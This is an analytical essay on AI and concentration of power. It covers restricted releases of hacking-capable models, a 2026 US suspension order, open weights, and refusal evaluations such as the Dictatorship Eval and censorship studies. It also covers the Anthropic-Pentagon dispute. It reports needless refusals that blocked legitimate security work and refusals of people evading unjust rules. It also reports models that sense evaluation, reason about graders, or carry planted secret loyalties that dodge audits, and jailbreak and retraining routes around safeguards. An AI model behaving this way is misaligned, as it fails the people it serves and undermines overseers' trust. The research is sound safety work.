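Seven years later, the models that developers held back could do far more damage. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic made an early version available to its staff on February 24, after a 24-hour review meant to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. On April 7 it announced that it would not release the model generally, and instead offered access to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited its use to cybersecurity.

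Anthropic chose to limit the release, although its safety policy did not require it to. Another company with the same policy could have chosen differently.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and says that more than 40 other organisations also have access to the model. The aim is to let defenders repair flaws before attackers get a similar model. Willison, an independent software developer who was not a partner, found the security risks credible and the delay in wider release a reasonable trade-off.

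Anthropic later offered one model at two levels of access. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a version that only vetted organisations can use, while the public gets the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Anthropic also extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

OpenAI made a similar split within one release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version reviews and patches code but refuses to write working demonstrations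 of an attack. A small group of testers was to get the advanced features first, followed by more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

OpenAI said it put safeguards in place because malicious people might use Astra and because the model might take harmful actions nobody had authorised. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial reason to offer vetted access as well as a safety reason.

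The public version's safety depends partly on how reliably it refuses harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses other filters and watches high-risk users across conversations. But because repeated attempts can succeed even when the model refuses most of them, developers who offer such a model to the public also want to monitor its use.

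Monitoring also creates logs that a hostile successor could inherit. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse. It plans to offer some business customers automated monitoring that runs on data stored in their own systems. Like contact-tracing apps that keep data on people's phones, this would leave less data in one place for a new ruler to find.

### The suspension of June 2026

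In early June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). It set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, and can choose those partners together with the government. The law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

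On June 12 the government instead used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It said the method had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. This is only Anthropic's account, and the company said the government's letter gave no details.

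Two weeks later the government let roughly 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Quartz (2026). It lifted the restrictions at the end of June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on rules for future models. The Commerce Department said it could reimpose the restrictions. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

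Whether or not the order was justified, a single letter had cut off customers all over the world. A government that wanted to stay in power could cut off newspapers, auditors or opposition parties in the same way while keeping the model for its own agencies. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. That would make the power harder to abuse quietly, though customers would still depend on one supplier.

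### The case for open weights

No order could have taken the model away from people who had already downloaded it. This is the best argument for open weights as a check on rulers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a related case in an essay that August. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he considers control by a single entity AI's biggest risk. He objected to the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power", according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*.

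The same day, Meta publicly released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, and promised to do the same for a version of its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. It had earlier withheld Muse Spark's weights on safety grounds. Zuckerberg said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them.

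Meta also has business reasons for this position. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Zuckerberg complained about American restrictions that benefit foreign competitors. The essay's timing was also awkward. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, point out that it appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

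A model that runs on a laptop gives a journalist or a small opposition party useful help that nobody can switch off, but it is weaker than what a government can run in a data centre. Publishing developers' strongest models would bring citizens closer to parity, but it would also give those models to every secret police force that had lacked one. Chinese operators have apparently already used Meta's Llama to build a tool for watching protesters.

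### Does restriction make a coup more likely?

Holding a model back can raise the risk of a coup, because it creates the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, although outside testers, including government organisations, also evaluated it. A company that limits access also decides which institutions can defend themselves against the kinds of attack its model makes possible, so plotters know whom to bribe, threaten or infiltrate.

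But wide release could reduce the number of people a plot needs. A group that wanted to shut down a capital's phones and electricity on the night of a coup would once have had to recruit a team of skilled hackers, any of whom might have revealed the plan. With a model like Mythos and no safeguards, a handful of people might manage it. If so, as the number of holders grew, the second term in the formula would at some point stop falling and start to rise, because each new holder would be another possible plotter as well as another possible check.

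Which effect is larger probably depends on how quickly defenders can use the same capability. Software flaws may be unusual among dangers because a defender who finds one first can remove it permanently. It therefore makes sense to restrict a hacking model for some months and then release it more widely. A delay does less to protect people against a model that excels at propaganda or political strategy, because nobody can fix voters' susceptibility to manipulation the way they can fix a software flaw.

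### Warning defenders before release

When security researchers find a flaw in a program, they usually tell its maker privately and publish the details after the maker has had time to fix it. Proposals for coordinated disclosure would apply this practice to dangerous capabilities in AI models. A developer or outside tester who discovered one would report it to a coordinator, probably in government, who would alert the agencies and companies best placed to prepare. If tests showed that a new model could break into the software that runs power grids, for instance, grid operators could strengthen their systems before the developer released the model.

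The American order of June 2026 includes something similar. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it directs the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The proposals would also cover what AI models can do.

Coordinated disclosure protects against misuse by outsiders much better than against misuse by rulers, because a coordinator who answers to the president would give the president early notice of every powerful new capability. Forethought recommends that developers also inform legislators from all major parties, independent auditors and many of their own employees, so that no single office has the information to itself.

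### Sharing with several independent parties

Forethought strongly advises against leaving only one actor with access to a model's dangerous capabilities. Blocking everyone's access is safe only if nobody can bypass the restrictions, because a lone insider who did so would have sole access.

How widely to share access depends on the capability. Forethought would give hacking capabilities first to people who protect critical systems, then widen access once they have repaired the worst flaws. It would make help with strategy public where possible, but keep weapons design restricted and have several government bodies oversee it. Where the public can't have a capability, trusted parties such as auditors, legislators from different parties and foreign governments should get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. They would also need enough computing power to use it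 effectively.

Project Glasswing is only a partial solution. Its partners are well suited to finding software flaws, but Anthropic did not choose them to monitor a government. The American order also lets the government help choose trusted partners, which is a weakness if the government itself needs checking.

Armies face the same problem when they buy AI. Forethought wants them to use several suppliers, so that secret loyalties planted by one supplier would not be enough for a coup. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, again an invented figure. If an army buys from three independent suppliers and a plotter needs the systems of at least two, the risk falls to about 0.7 per cent. But if any one supplier's robots could take the capital by themselves, the risk rises to about 14 per cent, because a plotter needs only one of the three to be compromised. Buying from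 several suppliers helps only if each supplier's share is too small for a coup on its own. The protection also fails if all three build their robots with the same company's AI, so Forethought also recommends using models from different developers.

A single national AI project would concentrate access to AI. Forethought accepts that such a project could reduce reckless competition and better protect model weights from foreign spies, but opposes it unless other risks make it necessary. If a government creates one, Forethought suggests letting several organisations sell access to the project's models.

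Sharing access achieves little if a chief executive can secretly make a different version of the model. Forethought wants security that constrains the most senior people in the company as well as keeping strangers out. Different teams would control different stages of training, and several people would review the code. Staff would also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, which changes if anyone alters them, and keep copies in several places. The fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that somebody planted during training.

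Forethought also suggests that developers could avoid training versions without safeguards. That would be hard to reconcile with safety testing, because testers need to know what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Anthropic, for example, used a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview with no safeguards in some of its risk assessments. For versions like this, Forethought proposes logging every use or requiring permission from more than one person, and having a team try to break those rules under realistic conditions.

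## Experiments on whether AI models refuse to serve repression

A "helpful only" model answers almost anything because its developer has not trained it to refuse. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. It learns to refuse later, when the developer trains it on graded answers to make the kinds that get good grades more likely. Several developers publish the rules behind those grades in a model specification, which describes how the model should behave and what it must refuse. Many also run filters on their own servers, separate from the model, to catch requests or answers that break the rules.

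A model that refused to sort protesters by how dangerous they seemed would do part of what reluctant officials and soldiers have done. Researchers can easily test whether a model refuses by making the request, while most claims about future rulers are harder to test.

### What two developers ask of their models

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic raises much the same concern as Forethought, that AI could replace the many people whose help an illegitimate seizure of power has required. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even when the request comes from Anthropic. One of the constitution's few absolute rules, which no instruction or argument can override, forbids Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society,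 the armed forces or the economy.

Most requests are far less extreme, and for these Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how legitimate the use of power is. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, such as an election, or through fraud or by getting around constitutional limits. It should also consider whether that person is acting openly and can still be held to account by courts, voters and the press.

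OpenAI's Model Spec is less detailed on this point. The December 2025 version lists persecution and mass surveillance among the severe harms that OpenAI's models should never facilitate, and commits OpenAI to not letting anyone use its models to erode participation in civic life. OpenAI's fixed rules override instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' instructions override those of their users. A ministry that bought access therefore could not cancel the rule on persecution by telling the model to ignore it. But OpenAI wrote these red lines as commitments about how it will let others use its models, and it does not instruct the models to refuse OpenAI itself as explicitly as Anthropic instructs its models to refuse Anthropic.

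Both companies can rewrite their own documents, so Anthropic's rule binds Anthropic only as long as Anthropic keeps it. If the company goes badly wrong, the constitution allows Claude to stop helping, but Claude should not lie, sabotage work or resist retraining, and for now it should more or less rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Claude is therefore not supposed to do what the Chilean air force commander did in 1988, when he told reporters that Pinochet had lost. Anthropic has a good reason for this caution, since a model that would deceive its developer to stop a coup might also do so because it had misread the situation or been tricked.

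The constitution covers Claude models for general access. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

### Law-following AI

In 2025 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a different standard called law-following AI. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that carry out whatever their principal orders, legal or not. A law-following agent would refuse to break at least the most important laws, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law, even on its principal's orders. O'Keefe and colleagues think this standard matters most for governments' own agents. They would give AI systems legal duties but not legal rights, and they suggest governments could require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it in a sensitive role.

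The attraction of AI agents that follow the law is that neither the developer nor the model has to decide which rulers are legitimate, because legislatures have written the rules in public and courts interpret them. An army of such agents would refuse an obviously illegal order to surround parliament, whoever gave it.

Law-following AI is vulnerable to a ruler who changes the law. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of the census, and a law-following census system would then have handed over the names. Singapore took about a month to pass a law allowing police access to its contact-tracing data. In Delhi, no dedicated law covers facial recognition, so a law-following face matcher might have had no clear reason to refuse the police.

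Making a ruler change the law first is still useful because it takes time and happens in public, which gives opponents and judges a chance to respond. The proposal therefore protects a country much better against plotters who don't yet control the legislature than against a government that does. It also needs to specify who interprets the law in a crisis, when a president and a supreme court may each insist the other is acting illegally.

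Anthropic's constitution partly addresses this problem. It says that laws may fail to prevent dangerous concentrations of power, or may change in ways that make such concentrations more likely, and that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. This guidance still applies when a ruler changes the law, but it requires Claude to make a political judgment.

### Plain requests to ChatGPT

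Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested ChatGPT as a member of the public would first meet it. They used the free website without logging in and started a new conversation for each request. Their 110 requests fell into seven categories:

- planning surveillance infrastructure
- targeting individuals
- writing surveillance code
- disinformation and censorship
- inferring private facts, such as someone's health or politics
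- planning systems that monitor people with little human review
- combinations of these

They based the categories on earlier research into the risks of language models and on reports of real systems, including the Xinjiang platform. They tried out early requests in March 2026 and ran the final set in May.

ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 (60 per cent) of the 55 requests that stated the task in plain language, and with 40 of the other 55, which disguised their purpose. The two sets asked for different things, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the disguises.

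The kind of task seems to have mattered a good deal. Among the plain requests, ChatGPT helped with six of the seven about infrastructure but only four of the eleven about disinformation and censorship. These numbers are small, but the difference is probably because a request to plan a camera network reads like an engineering question, while the purpose of a request for a propaganda campaign is usually clear.

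Some answers combined refusal with help. When plainly asked about a government tool for suppressing protest, ChatGPT declined to help identify or "neutralise" dissidents, but then described how such a system would draw on different kinds of data to find organisers. Anyone who identified refusals by looking for an apology would have counted this answer as one. Hussain and Vincent ran two standard automated scoring tools on four answers that contained both a refusal and code, and the tools rated all four as largely harmless. The researchers still considered the code harmful, although it did less than requested.

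One person classified all the answers by hand. Two other AI models, each given two sets of instructions for the same task, agreed with that person between 84.5 and 95.5 per cent of the time, so the labels are probably not idiosyncratic. But Hussain and Vincent warn that the rates apply to their set of prompts and not to the model in general. The number of possible surveillance requests is effectively unlimited, and they revised their prompts after seeing how ChatGPT answered the early ones. A different set could have produced a rate of 20 or 90 per cent. They also ran each request without a disguise only once, and OpenAI's website did not show exactly which model was answering.

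The study is therefore good evidence that a widely used chatbot would give detailed help with many such tasks on request, though it is weak evidence of how often this happens. It also doesn't establish how much the help adds, because Hussain and Vincent did not compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search, and they agree that much of the material probably already exists, scattered across manuals and forums. They doubt that lacking ChatGPT's help would stop a skilled surveillance engineer, but think that a less skilled person, or a state with little technical capacity, could gain a meaningful advantage from having everything combined and adapted in one conversation.

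### SocialHarmBench

Many of those requests could have come from someone with a decent purpose. *SocialHarmBench* (2025) leaves out any request that could plausibly be innocent. Its 585 prompts cover seven categories, including surveillance, propaganda and political manipulation, and draw on real events in 34 countries. Automated classifiers score the answers, and much of the testing examines how models respond when someone tries to defeat their safeguards. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, complied at very high rates under such attacks.

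Leaving out ambiguous requests makes the answers easier to score but the test less realistic, because an interior ministry that wanted help with a blacklist would probably ask for a "risk register". *SocialHarmBench* is most informative about users who run a model themselves and can attack its safeguards for as long as they like, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can.

### The Dictatorship Eval

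In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall presents a test with 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods, such as building a mass surveillance system, spreading strategic disinformation, hiding an AI model's safety problems from inspectors and using customers' data to find a company's critics. The scenarios have six levels of difficulty, which vary in how openly the user states the purpose. At the easiest level, the user asks directly. Harder levels use euphemisms, spread the request over several messages or put it in a document. At the hardest level, the user asks for a routine change to a computer program whose other files make its repressive purpose plain.

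In March 2026 Hall put all 138 scenarios to five models. AI judges scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more meant that the model had refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part. No model judged its own answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. Claude and GPT-5.4 also resisted requests made in stages over a conversation, while DeepSeek complied with all of these.

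These differences almost disappeared at the hardest level, where all five models made nearly all the changes Hall asked for. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in the database of a social credit system. Claude Opus 4.6 added logging to a program that gave worse answers to users it classed as critics of the company. In a rare exception, Claude declined to improve code for finding political dissidents and disrupting their activities.

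Some of the scenarios are relevant to whether a model would refuse its own developer. When a version of GPT-5.4 was asked to write guidelines that gave less weight to sources critical of OpenAI, it wrote them, with a warning that they might discriminate between viewpoints. But a request about OpenAI from an outsider is very different from an order from OpenAI's chief executive. Hall says the test can't show what someone with special access inside a laboratory or government could get a model to do. He had also not yet checked the AI judges' scores against human scores.

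The coding result matters most for population control, because governments build systems out of small technical tasks. A typist who copied cards for the Dutch registration office in 1941 also had a small task, and could do it without asking what the catalogue was for. In Hall's scenarios, the purpose was written in the files the model had to work on, so the model seems to have failed to pay attention to context, which developers can train it to do.

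### Newer runs

At the end of May 2026, Hall reported in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic was using his scenarios to both train and evaluate its models, under the name "Undermining liberal democracy". He wrote that Anthropic's results showed that Claude Opus 4.8 had improved further and that the company's Mythos model might do better still.

Training on a test makes the test less informative, because a model can learn to recognise its scenarios without becoming any better at noticing repression elsewhere. Hall wants a larger set that stays secret, and a later version of the leaderboard uses 103 scenarios that he has held back, across nine levels of difficulty. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* copied the overall scores for 20 models on July 20, 2026, including these:

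| Model | Developer | Scenarios resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 91.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 91.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 85.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 53.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 11.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% |

These figures are second-hand and warrant some caution. The article also says that Llama 4 Maverick refused every direct request, which can't be true if it resisted nothing overall. Small gaps mean little, since Claude Opus 4.7 beat its successor by only two points, or two scenarios out of 103.

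The large gaps are more believable. Meta's two models are at opposite ends of the table, so a developer can apparently change this behaviour greatly between models. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also differ, though both are Chinese, so country of origin doesn't determine the behaviour. For someone designing with a hostile ruler in mind, the bottom of the table matters as much as the top, because a ministry whose requests Claude refuses can use DeepSeek instead. The Chinese operators whom OpenAI caught in 2026 were already running DeepSeek models on their own machines.

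A model may also behave better in a test than in real use. In its system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model adheres well to its constitution, but also mentions "concerning hints" that the model can tell when it is being evaluated, and a tendency to reason about how graders will mark its answers. The company thinks the effect on behaviour was modest. Still, a scenario about rigging an election looks much more like a test than a real official's spreadsheet does.

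*AuAu* (2026) uses questions from psychology, behavioural scenarios and realistic prompts to measure whether a model's answers lean towards authoritarian attitudes, not whether it would help an authoritarian. DystopiaBench tests whether models comply when harmful requests escalate gradually. Its developer, who has sought funding through Manifund, wants to repeat each run and average the results, which is sensible because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

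### Refusal that serves the state

A model can also refuse to help the people a ruler wants to control. Since 2023, Chinese regulations have required providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* whether models' refusals follow the same political distinctions as Chinese censorship.

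Earlier research found that censors in China often tolerate harsh criticism of the government but remove posts that could prompt collective action. Criticism can help a ruler find out about corrupt or incompetent officials. A call to gather in a square is more dangerous to the ruler because people are much more willing to protest when they expect others to turn up.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models from the United States, China and the open-weight community. In one experiment, they changed only where a request was set, using China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. In the other, they changed whether the request involved organising people and whether it favoured the government. As a hypothetical example of the first experiment, a user might ask for a leaflet inviting residents to a rally, first in a Chinese city and then in a Canadian one. A model that is cautious only about rallies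 should respond to both requests in the same way.

The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse an otherwise identical request when it concerned China. Their refusals also depended more on whether a request would organise people than on which side it supported. They refused to help with peaceful pro-government rallies more often than they refused requests that merely expressed an opinion. This pattern makes sense if the concern is that citizens will learn to organise, whereas a model trained to protect the government's reputation would have no reason to refuse help with a rally supporting it.

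The models were also less precise than the censors. They refused some ordinary criticism that posed little risk of organising anyone, even though they could distinguish criticism from organising when asked. Developers have an incentive to block too much, since they may be penalised for allowing an answer they should have blocked but not for blocking one needlessly. When users wrote in Chinese, the models deflected questions more often than they openly refused them, which makes the restriction harder to notice. The models that refused most were not the hardest to get round.

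The experiments show that these refusals depend on whether a request concerns China, but not that Chinese regulation caused them. Liu and colleagues point out that a model's country of origin also affects its training data, its design and other choices by its developer. The pattern appeared among open-weight models too, so a company in Nairobi that downloads a Chinese model may find that it won't help a user plan a march in Shanghai. The experiments could not determine whether the restriction is in the weights, which are part of any downloaded copy, or in a filter on the developer's servers, which a downloaded copy would not use.

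Some political requests are dangerous, so refusing one is not always censorship. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish safety refusals from censorship using 3,600 prompts. They based half on tweets that had been removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia, and half on questions that are sensitive in China, which they also rewrote for five other countries. For each prompt, they wrote a neutral version that only asked whether the model could answer questions about the topic. They counted any refusal of the neutral version as censorship because they saw no safety reason for it.

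If *R*ᵣ is the share of original prompts that a model refuses and *R*꜀ is the share of neutral ones, their measure is

*S* = 1 − *R*꜀/*R*ᵣ

If a model refuses 40 per cent of the originals and 10 per cent of the neutral versions, *S* is 0.75, meaning that three-quarters of the refusals disappeared when the provocative wording was removed. The remaining refusals, 10 per cent of the neutral versions, count as censorship.

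The study tested seven models and concluded that most practised some form of censorship. Only two of the seven came from Chinese developers, so the finding isn't limited to Chinese models. The measure is rough, because a model that refuses a neutral question about a dangerous-sounding topic, such as bomb attacks, may be overcautious rather than politically motivated. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also old by now.

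The censorship studies weaken the case for relying on trained refusal to restrain rulers, because another developer can train a model to refuse protesters with the same technique Anthropic uses to train Claude to refuse secret police. They also give a concrete example of the weakness of law-following AI, since a model that faithfully followed China's rules on generative AI would refuse much of what these models refused.

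### Requests that look like ordinary engineering

On present evidence, refusal mainly stops people who are open about what they want, because a model usually has only the information the user provides. The code for matching faces across 500 live cameras would be much the same whether the user was running a stadium, looking for a lost child or hunting for demonstrators. An official can lie about the purpose, or divide the work so that no single request reveals it.

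Forcing a ministry to hide a project's purpose from its own AI system may be more useful than it sounds, because the ministry must then write misleading instructions, split up the work and employ people who know the real purpose, any of whom might talk. Hiding the purpose should also get harder as AI takes on whole projects, because a system that designs, builds and runs a blacklist needs to know much more about it than one that fixes a single bug.

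Hall concludes from the coding results that models should be able to recognise what they are helping to build. He leaves what should happen next to laws, contracts and democratic institutions. A model might refuse, ask who authorised the work, or add a warning. A warning would do little to restrain a determined ruler, but it could alert a junior programmer who had not thought about what the code was for.

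### Refusals that block legitimate work

A model that refused everything connected with surveillance would fail both police searching for murderers and human rights researchers who take surveillance systems apart to learn how they work. *The Alignment Tax* describes a similar problem in computer security. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. The staff then did the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers.

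Live in the Future also argues that the training that makes a model refuse a dictator makes it useless for ordinary work, and describes Claude Fable 5 as refusing 91 per cent of requests. This misreads the score, which is the share of deliberately authoritarian scenarios that Fable resisted. It doesn't measure how Fable handles legitimate requests, such as help with a town council's traffic cameras. Anthropic reports that unnecessary refusals fell substantially from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, so they don't have to rise along with refusals of repressive requests. A fair test would pair each repressive request with a legitimate one for the same technical task, and give credit only to models that could tell them apart. Liu and colleagues' method of changing one detail at a time would suit this well.

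Needless refusals can also help a ruler by accident. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models with safety training routinely refuse to help people get round rules, even when the rules are absurd, deeply unjust or imposed by an illegitimate authority. Someone living under a dictatorship who asks how to evade a ban on meetings may therefore be told to obey the law, even if the regime has had no influence on the model. Developers who want their models to resist repression have to consider whether the models will help its victims as well as refuse its perpetrators.

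### Control over the training

Trained refusals last only as long as whoever controls the training wants them to. Anyone who has a finished model's weights can retrain it for a tiny fraction of what it cost to build. Kimi K3's 90.3 per cent applies to the version that Moonshot released. A ministry that downloaded that version could train the refusals away, or at least weaken them, without anyone outside knowing.

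Keeping a model on its developer's servers helps protect it from misuse by the ministry, but not by the developer. An executive or a government with power over the company could use one of the "helpful only" versions that the company keeps for safety testing. Hall writes in Free Systems that the head of a leading laboratory or a powerful official will always be able to get round a model's guardrails, and that restraining such people requires rules outside the model.

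Compared with the measures that limited contact-tracing apps, trained refusal is among the weakest protections against a ruler who takes over the whole system. The new ruler can remove the refusal in an afternoon and get everything it blocked, whereas data deleted before the handover stays deleted. Trained refusal is much more effective against a user who only rents access, such as a police force that buys a service from a company it doesn't control.

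Testing a model from outside won't reliably reveal a secret change either. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found in an experiment on small models that outside testers rarely detected a planted loyalty unless they knew whom it served.

### A model that judges legitimacy

Even if a model reliably refused whatever it judged to be repression, a great deal would depend on its judgment. When the American government used tax and health records to enforce immigration law in 2025, for example, judges allowed parts of the effort and blocked others. A model asked to match addresses in those records before the courts had ruled would have taken a side whether it agreed or refused.

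Hall presents two objections to refusal. First, a request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could describe honest public administration or the beginnings of repression, depending on facts the model doesn't have. Second, if private companies train their models to refuse whatever the companies consider authoritarian, they put themselves above an elected government. Lazar raised the second objection to Apple and Google's choice of a contact-tracing design.

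People refuse orders individually and for their own reasons. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers independently has a 30 per cent chance of refusing an order to fire on a crowd. About 300 will refuse, and the commander can be almost certain of serious trouble. If the soldiers are replaced with 1,000 copies of one model that has a 30 per cent chance of judging the order illegitimate, and all the copies judge alike, there is a 70 per cent chance that none refuses and a 30 per cent chance that all do. The average number of refusals is the same, but a plotter would much prefer the second army. So might a foreign invader who learned how to make the model see a lawful defence as a crime. Using models from several developers would restore some of the variety.

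Reserving firm refusal for flagrant cases, such as cancelling an election by force, would limit the model's power and leave disputed policies to courts and voters. Anthropic's absolute rule is about as narrow as this. But function creep rarely looks flagrant at any single step, so a model that refuses only when a coup is obvious may already have built the blacklist that made the coup possible.

Refusing also gives a model less power than acting does, because an official can give the refused job to someone else. This argument works well while ministries still have human staff. If a government had replaced its staff with AI, a refusal would amount to a veto, and it would matter very much who had written the model's rules.

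## The 2026 dispute over limits on US military use of Claude

Whoever writes the rules for the AI models a government relies on has some power over what that government can do. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, made this complaint in early 2026 after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had set these limits in a contract, a safeguard separate from training a model to refuse. The dispute is a rare test of whether a supplier's contract can restrain a government.

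### How the limits worked

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and that July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. These details come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued in August in one of the two lawsuits over the dispute.

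Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude, filters its use, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov had much weaker monitoring. Software gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser than the ordinary one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

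Judge Lin described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If an official had asked Claude to profile thousands of Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak.

This is the commitment problem again, because even a large penalty deters little when a breach is very unlikely to be discovered. The clause could still help by giving officials who objected to an order a clear rule to cite and a clear breach to report. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon broke the limits in the two years they applied, but hardly anyone outside the government could check.

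### From negotiation to blacklisting

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss offering Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, from December 4 until early March. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

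Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that none of the Pentagon's many other vendors had ever raised them, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

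On February 26, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He refused the Pentagon's terms and offered to help it switch suppliers.

President Trump replied on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated March 3, was much narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to customers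 who used Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts.

Negotiations continued after the designation. The next day, March 4, Michael emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9.

### What "lawful" allows

The surveillance limit matters because American agencies can lawfully obtain a great deal of information about people they don't suspect of anything. Apps and websites record where users go and what they read, and data brokers sell these records. Bang and Gallagher, in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, report that agencies including the Defense Department have bought location and browsing data from these brokers.

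In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But a 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found that agencies regarded data on sale as "publicly available information", which they could buy and analyse without a warrant. The report also warned that officials could misuse the data to pry into private lives.

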